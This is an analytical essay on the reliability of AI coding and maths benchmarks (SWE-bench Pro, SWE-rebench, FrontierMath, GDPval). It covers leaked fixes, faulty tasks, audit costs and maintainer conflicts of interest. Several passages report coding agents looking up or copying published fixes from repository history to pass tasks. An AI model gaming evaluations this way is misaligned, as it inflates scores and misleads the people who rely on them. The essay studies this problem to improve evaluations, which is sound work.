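Even SWE-rebench's newest tasks have public answers. If agents can look up fixes for both old and new tasks, their scores on the two sets may be similar, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the old score wasn't inflated. New tasks therefore need sealed runs too.

The same applies to hidden tasks from public repositories. An agent given a task from SWE-bench Pro's held-out set could search for the fix just as it could for a public task. If Scale compared scores on the held-out and public sets without sealing the test runs, lookup could raise both scores, and the difference between them would be a poor measure of lookup.

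Lookup may also account for part of the drop from SWE-bench Pro's public tasks to its commercial ones. It probably explains little of Opus 4.6's 4.8-point drop, because that model lost little in Cursor's sealed runs. GPT-5.4 dropped 15.7 points, but Jain reports that GPT models generally lost less from sealing than the newest Claude models did. This suggests that lookup isn't the main cause of GPT-5.4's drop either, though the comparison is rough because Scale used a different harness from Cursor's.

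Testing the same model on both sets, with and without restrictions, would give a better estimate. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Open run | Sealed run | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tasks | 80% | 68% | 12 |
| Private tasks | 65% | 62% | 3 |

The private tasks have no published fixes, so their 3-point drop estimates the effect of losing documentation and other ordinary help. Subtracting it from the 12-point drop on public tasks leaves about 9 points that come from looking up fixes. The original gap between public and private scores was 15 points, and the remaining 6 could come from memory, familiarity with the repositories, tuning towards the benchmark or a difference in difficulty.

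Sealing a test run doesn't remove what a model has already learned. Epoch AI's restrictions on SWE-bench Verified prevent lookup, but a model that knows the username fix can still write it from memory. If the model would otherwise have looked up the fix, sealing won't change its result on that task, and the drop in its score will understate the combined effect of memory and lookup. A sealed run on tasks created after the model's release avoids both memory and lookup, provided nobody updates the model in the meantime.

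## Task errors, costs of checking and trust in maintainers

A faulty task can widen the gap between public and hidden scores, just as a leaked one can. If the tests require something the instructions don't mention, an agent that has seen the original fix can pass, while an equally capable agent that hasn't will probably fail. Outsiders have found many such faults in public benchmarks because they can read the tasks. With a private set, they have to rely on the maintainers, who may be unable to afford to check every task and may have a commercial interest in the results.

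### OpenAI's two audits

Before it stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, OpenAI investigated why models kept failing some of the tasks. It ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

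In 49 tasks the tests were too strict. One comes from Pylint, a Python code checker that can also draw diagrams of a program's classes. The task is to make the diagrams show the data types written in the code, as in `a : String`. The developer who fixed this happened to name a helper function `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. An agent that produces the right diagrams without a function of that name fails before any test runs.

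Another 26 tasks had underspecified prompts. One was based on a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three bugs in the same function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fix the bug they were told about and still fail.

Low-coverage tests have the opposite fault of letting incomplete solutions pass. For example, the Django username bug affects two validators, so tests that checked only one would accept a solution that fixed only that one. The audit of Verified was unlikely to find such faults because it started from tasks a model had failed.

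The 59.4% applies only to those 138 difficult tasks. The 82 faulty ones make up 16% of Verified, though the other 362 tasks may have faults too. All 82 had passed the three-person screening in 2024. If none of them could be solved and the rest were sound, a perfect agent would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which would leave only 2.7 percentage points for real progress.

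OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks:

1. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task. It flagged 286 tasks.
2. AI agents examined each flagged task inside its repository, where they could run the tests. After several passes, a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
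3. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its five-month-old recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. It blames the way such tasks originate. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, rather than to define what any correct solution must do.

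The true figure could be higher, because the engineers never looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. It could also be lower if reviewers wrongly called some tasks broken. OpenAI doesn't report mixing in any unflagged tasks, which would have shown how often reviewers call an ordinary task broken.

OpenAI also had something to gain from the benchmark's decline. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's coding product Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored only 31 points on SWE-bench Pro but 64 to 84 on other tests. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding index because some models had copied fixes from the repositories' history. After the change, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. OpenAI's interest in the outcome is a reason to check its findings, which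 anyone can do because the tasks are public. In an Open Library task, for example, the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

Scale does not appear to have published a reply. On Scale Labs, it presents the benchmark's human-written additions as the answer to underspecified issues, since they clarify the requirements without discarding the task. Scale reportedly released a corrected version in September with 89 fewer tasks than the original, which suggests it accepted some of the criticism. It may also have repaired other tasks.

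### How faulty tasks distort score gaps

OpenAI's engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, or about 69. In the other 180 or so broken tasks, a correct solution may fail. An agent that failed all 180 could score at most 75%. In Cursor's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% with open access to the web and the repository's history, so it must have passed at least 86 of those 180 tasks. With that access blocked, it scored 73.0%, just below the 75% limit.

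Some of those passes may be legitimate, because an agent can sometimes infer an unstated name from the conventions in nearby code. But an agent that copies a leaked fix always gets the name right. Leaked answers therefore help agents more on faulty tasks than on sound ones, particularly when the agents can solve most of the sound tasks unaided.

This affects any comparison between public and hidden tasks. Suppose 30% of the tasks in both sets have tests that require an unstated detail, and an agent solves 60% of the sound tasks in each:

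| | Public set | Hidden set |
|---|---|---|
| Points from sound tasks (70% of the set) | 42 | 42 |
| Share of faulty tasks passed | half, using leaked answers | none |
| Points from faulty tasks (30% of the set) | 15 | 0 |
| Total score | 57% | 42% |

The 15-point gap does come from leaked answers, but the agent does equally well on the sound tasks in both sets, so the gap isn't evidence that it is worse at fixing unfamiliar bugs. If the maintainers removed the faulty tasks, the agent would score 60% on each set.

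Outsiders can't count the faulty tasks in a private set, let alone remove them. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI announced in November 2024, shows how long errors can survive, even though expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing another 12. The public could read only 12 problems in total, so it couldn't have found most of the errors.

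Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, while model rankings stayed similar. The old version had therefore been better for ranking models than for measuring how much mathematics they could do. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the three easier tiers of the old version. Epoch later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers. If correct answers to all 128 had been marked wrong, the highest possible score would have been about 57%, and GPT-5.4 Pro would have been close to it. Probably not all the errors had this effect, but the public had no way of knowing that the maximum might be so low.

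### Automated quality labels

Maintainers of rolling sets have only weeks to check each batch, so they rely heavily on software. Badertdinov and colleagues compared SWE-rebench's automatic quality ratings with 413 human judgements:

| Question | Accuracy of the trained model | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the tests check the fix properly? | 67% | 56% |
| Is the issue clear? | 79% | 80% |
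| Would the task take more than an hour? | 81% | 76% |

The rating of the tests is somewhat informative, but filtering by it would leave many faulty tasks in the set. Suppose the rating is right 67% of the time for both sound and faulty tests, and reviewers would fault the tests in 44 of every 100 tasks, the same share as in the 413 cases. The filter would keep about 38 of the 56 sound tasks and 14 or 15 of the 44 faulty ones. About 28% of the remaining tasks would be faulty, and the maintainers would have discarded a third of the sound ones.

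More recent AI reviewers are probably better than SWE-rebench's model, which read only the issue, the gold patch and the tests. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, could run the code and study failed attempts. Even so, the engineers marked 49 more tasks as broken than the agent-assisted review did. Similarly, according to the May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the full human review led to corrections or removals for 42%. Automated review is therefore useful for finding suspicious tasks, but a clean result from it is weak evidence that a task is sound.

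The maintainers of a rolling benchmark could use OpenAI's method before publishing each month's scores. They would run several strong models, have an AI reviewer inspect the tasks the models failed, and send the suspicious ones to engineers. They would also need to check a sample of passed tasks for tests that are too lenient.

### The cost of human review

The published counts show how much human checking these benchmarks have needed:

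| Review | Tasks | Reviewers per task | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench screening, 2024 | 1,699 | 3 | 5,097 |
| SWE-bench Verified audit | 138 | at least 6 | at least 828 |
| SWE-bench Pro audit | 286 | 5 | 1,430 |

OpenAI doesn't say how long a review took. If reviews averaged half an hour, the 2024 screening took about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one engineer. Reviewing all of SWE-rebench's 21,336 tasks the same way would take 32,000 hours.

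Reviewing only the tasks in a monthly test is much more realistic. If 44% of candidates have poor tests, the maintainers might need to review about 102 to end up with 57 tasks, the number SWE-rebench had in February 2026. Three reviews of each would take 153 hours, or almost four weeks for one engineer. At $100 an hour, the reviews would cost about $15,300, while running all 34 systems on that batch would cost an estimated $6,700 or so.

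An automated first pass reduces the work of checking tasks. OpenAI's filter cut the number of SWE-bench Pro tasks that needed human review by over 60%, from 731 to 286, but it may miss some faults.

Adding reviewers doesn't guarantee a sound task set either. Three people had approved each of the 82 faulty Verified tasks. Some faults are hard to see until a capable model submits a valid solution and fails. This may be why later audits, which had many failed attempts to study, found many more faults.

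### GDPval

GDPval, OpenAI's privately written benchmark, covers office work such as preparing documents, slides and spreadsheets. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience based each task on real work they had produced. A typical task takes an expert seven hours. Each task received at least three human reviews and an average of five, or about 6,600 in all.

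Patwardhan and colleagues had experts in the relevant occupation compare the model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. This avoids the Pylint problem of overly strict hidden tests, since a grader can accept any good solution. But each new model requires paying for new comparisons. Each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, and a comparison took over an hour on average. That is about 2,000 hours per model, or about $200,000 at $100 an hour. By contrast, a SWE-rebench batch cost about $320 to run on Claude Opus 4.6, and tests then graded the answers automatically.

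Expert graders also disagree. Two of them gave the same verdict 71% of the time, and an experimental automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models tended to use long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

GDPval's tasks were written privately, but OpenAI has published the prompts and reference files for the 220 tasks behind its main results. Newer models could have trained on these, although OpenAI didn't release the professionals' finished work. The other 1,100 tasks remain unpublished, and other developers have to trust OpenAI not to use them to improve its own models. The initial results show no obvious favouritism. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with work that graders judged as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

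Specialists wrote original problems for FrontierMath, and 42% of those problems still needed attention. Writing tasks privately protects against earlier exposure, but someone still has to check them, even when experts write them.

### What outsiders take on trust

Readers of a score on a private set have to assume that the tasks are sound and that no developer has had improper access to them. They must also trust the maintainers to report unfavourable results and not to let a financial interest affect their choices.

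ARC Prize has published the most detailed rules on these points. It accepts donations from AI companies, lists all its donors, and says sponsors get no special access to hidden tasks and no influence over testing. Staff and board members must disclose any personal interest in a company whose models they test, including shares, advisory roles and past or expected jobs, and stay out of decisions about that company. Three outside academics review the foundation's methods and data security but not individual results, so they might not notice an error in a particular score.

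ARC Prize also limits how long it can hold back a result. It must publish within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public, or within 30 days of the model's release if it isn't. Sponsors can't ask for more time. This prevents a company from hiding a bad result for a model it sells, but no deadline applies to a version that the company tests and then abandons. A company could therefore test several versions and release only the best, unless ARC Prize enforces its separate rule against using the benchmark as a development tool.

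Other maintainers have different interests, and outsiders can check their work to different degrees:

| Set | Maintainer | Possible conflict of interest | Tasks that outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize, a non-profit | donations and free credits from AI companies | 25 of 135 games |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, a research institute | OpenAI funded it | 12 of 338 problems |
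| SWE-rebench | Nebius | sells computing and receives credits from AI companies | all tasks, after each test |
| SWE-bench Pro | Scale AI | sells data for AI development | the public set only |
| CursorBench | Cursor | sells its own coding model | a few described examples |
| GDPval | OpenAI | sells models that it ranks | 220 of 1,320 tasks |

Formal rules matter least for SWE-rebench because anyone can read its tasks after a test and run the models again, even though Nebius has commercial reasons to please AI companies. Readers have to trust Scale and Cursor more, because outsiders can't repeat the tests on Scale's commercial set or on CursorBench. Nobody has shown that either company has altered a score. A conflict of interest can also influence less visible decisions, such as which tasks to include, how much effort to spend on configuring each model, or when to replace a version on which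 the company's own product does badly.

ARC Prize's rules are promises too, and the foundation enforces them itself. They are still valuable because they are specific enough for others to notice a violation. For example, an outsider can check whether a result came out within 30 days, but can't check a general assurance that the maintainer is independent.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

An undisclosed arrangement with OpenAI damaged Epoch in 2024–25. When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, many people understood that the problems would stay private. Epoch told the mathematicians who wrote them to sign confidentiality agreements and not to discuss the problems by email. On 20 December, OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3, and Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of its paper. That acknowledgement was the first public mention of OpenAI's involvement.

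A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing, until around o3's launch, that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the data. He said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

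Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to all of them and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch conceded that the contract would have allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and promised that in future it would disclose funding and access from the outset.

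OpenAI announced o3's score before Epoch had a held-out set to check it with. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was accurate. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that he said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out set, which it was still developing.

Commenters on the LessWrong post also pointed out that OpenAI could use the problems to compare many small experimental models and keep the changes that worked. This adaptive reuse wouldn't break a promise not to train on the problems, and it would give OpenAI an advantage over other companies, which could only have finished models tested.

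Later tests found no clear sign that OpenAI's access to problems had inflated its models' scores. On the hardest tier, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of OpenAI's 28 problems (18%) and 10 of the 20 withheld ones (50%), and concludes that there is "no evidence of over-fitting". GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the withheld problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of OpenAI's. On the easier tiers, it scored 52% on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the rest, a difference Epoch AI describes as statistically insignificant.

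These results make a large effect unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. The ten-point difference on the easier tiers has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from −5 to 25 points. On the hardest tier, the withheld problems may be easier, which could hide a benefit from access. A better test would compare OpenAI's models with those of Google and Anthropic, which never had the solutions. If OpenAI's models did better relative to the others on the 28 problems than on the 20, by more than chance would explain, that would suggest a benefit from access.

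Epoch's later arrangements have been more open. Its benchmark pages carry a notice about OpenAI's funding and access. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discloses that xAI paid for a test of Grok 4. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and published a score of 2%. Publishing a result that can't have pleased the customer is better evidence of editorial independence than the written commitment alone. Epoch also has a separate collection of unsolved problems, presented on the Open Problems page of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. It sells access to the programs that check solutions to these problems but promises the same access to everyone.

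### Audits, delayed publication and local testing

Maintainers can allow an outside audit without making a set public. Suppose Scale let independent engineers read 50 randomly chosen tasks from its 276 commercial ones, under a confidentiality agreement, and they found 15 faulty. The estimated fault rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 42%. At five reviewers per task and half an hour per review, the audit would take 125 hours. A sample of this size would be enough to tell whether the commercial tasks have far more faults than the public ones, which might partly explain why agents score lower on them.

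The auditors, not the maintainers, should draw the sample, and it should include tasks that models passed. The auditors should also have no stake in a competing model or benchmark, which rules out many of the people best placed to do the work. OpenAI, Cursor and Datacurve have all published useful criticism of SWE-bench Pro, but each has its own product or benchmark to promote.

Publishing retired tasks allows a fuller check. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026), mathematicians tested AI systems on ten unpublished research problems, then released the problems along with human and AI solutions, referee reports and logs, so anyone can now dispute a grade. But each problem can be used only once, and ten problems are too few for close comparisons, since the standard error of a 50% score is 16 points.

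The maintainers of a larger private benchmark could publish each version when its replacement is ready. Before the first test, they could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the tasks, a short code that would reveal any later change. Outsiders could then confirm that the released tasks are the ones used to test the models. But they could find errors only after companies had used the scores, and the method can't work for Scale's commercial code, which Scale has no right to release. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published benchmarks and marking them with canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that let developers find and exclude the files. These measures help only when developers want to avoid the tasks.

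Publishing logs can reveal problems earlier. Epoch AI's change log for FrontierMath records two faulty problems found in January 2026. One had a grading error, so Epoch could re-grade the old answers. The other had a faulty statement, so Epoch reran it, but only for models that had scored over 10%. Full logs would expose private tasks, but maintainers could publish a table of which models passed which tasks, identifying the tasks only by number. Outsiders could then make more precise, task-by-task comparisons between models and spot tasks that every strong model fails. A list of all completed runs, including unpublished ones, would also make selective reporting harder.

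Maintainers can best protect against new leaks by running the model on their own computers, but this is possible only if the developer releases the model's weights, and a large model may need expensive hardware. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Epoch compromised by sending the problems to an independent hosting company, Fireworks, so that DeepSeek wouldn't receive them. Epoch had to trust Fireworks instead, and frequent connection errors forced it to use a random sample of 100 problems from the easier tiers.

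Evaluators have less choice about where they send tasks when they test closed models. When technical issues interrupted its automated test of GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. To measure whether OpenAI had benefited from the 28 problems it already held, Epoch had to send the 20 it was withholding to OpenAI's servers.
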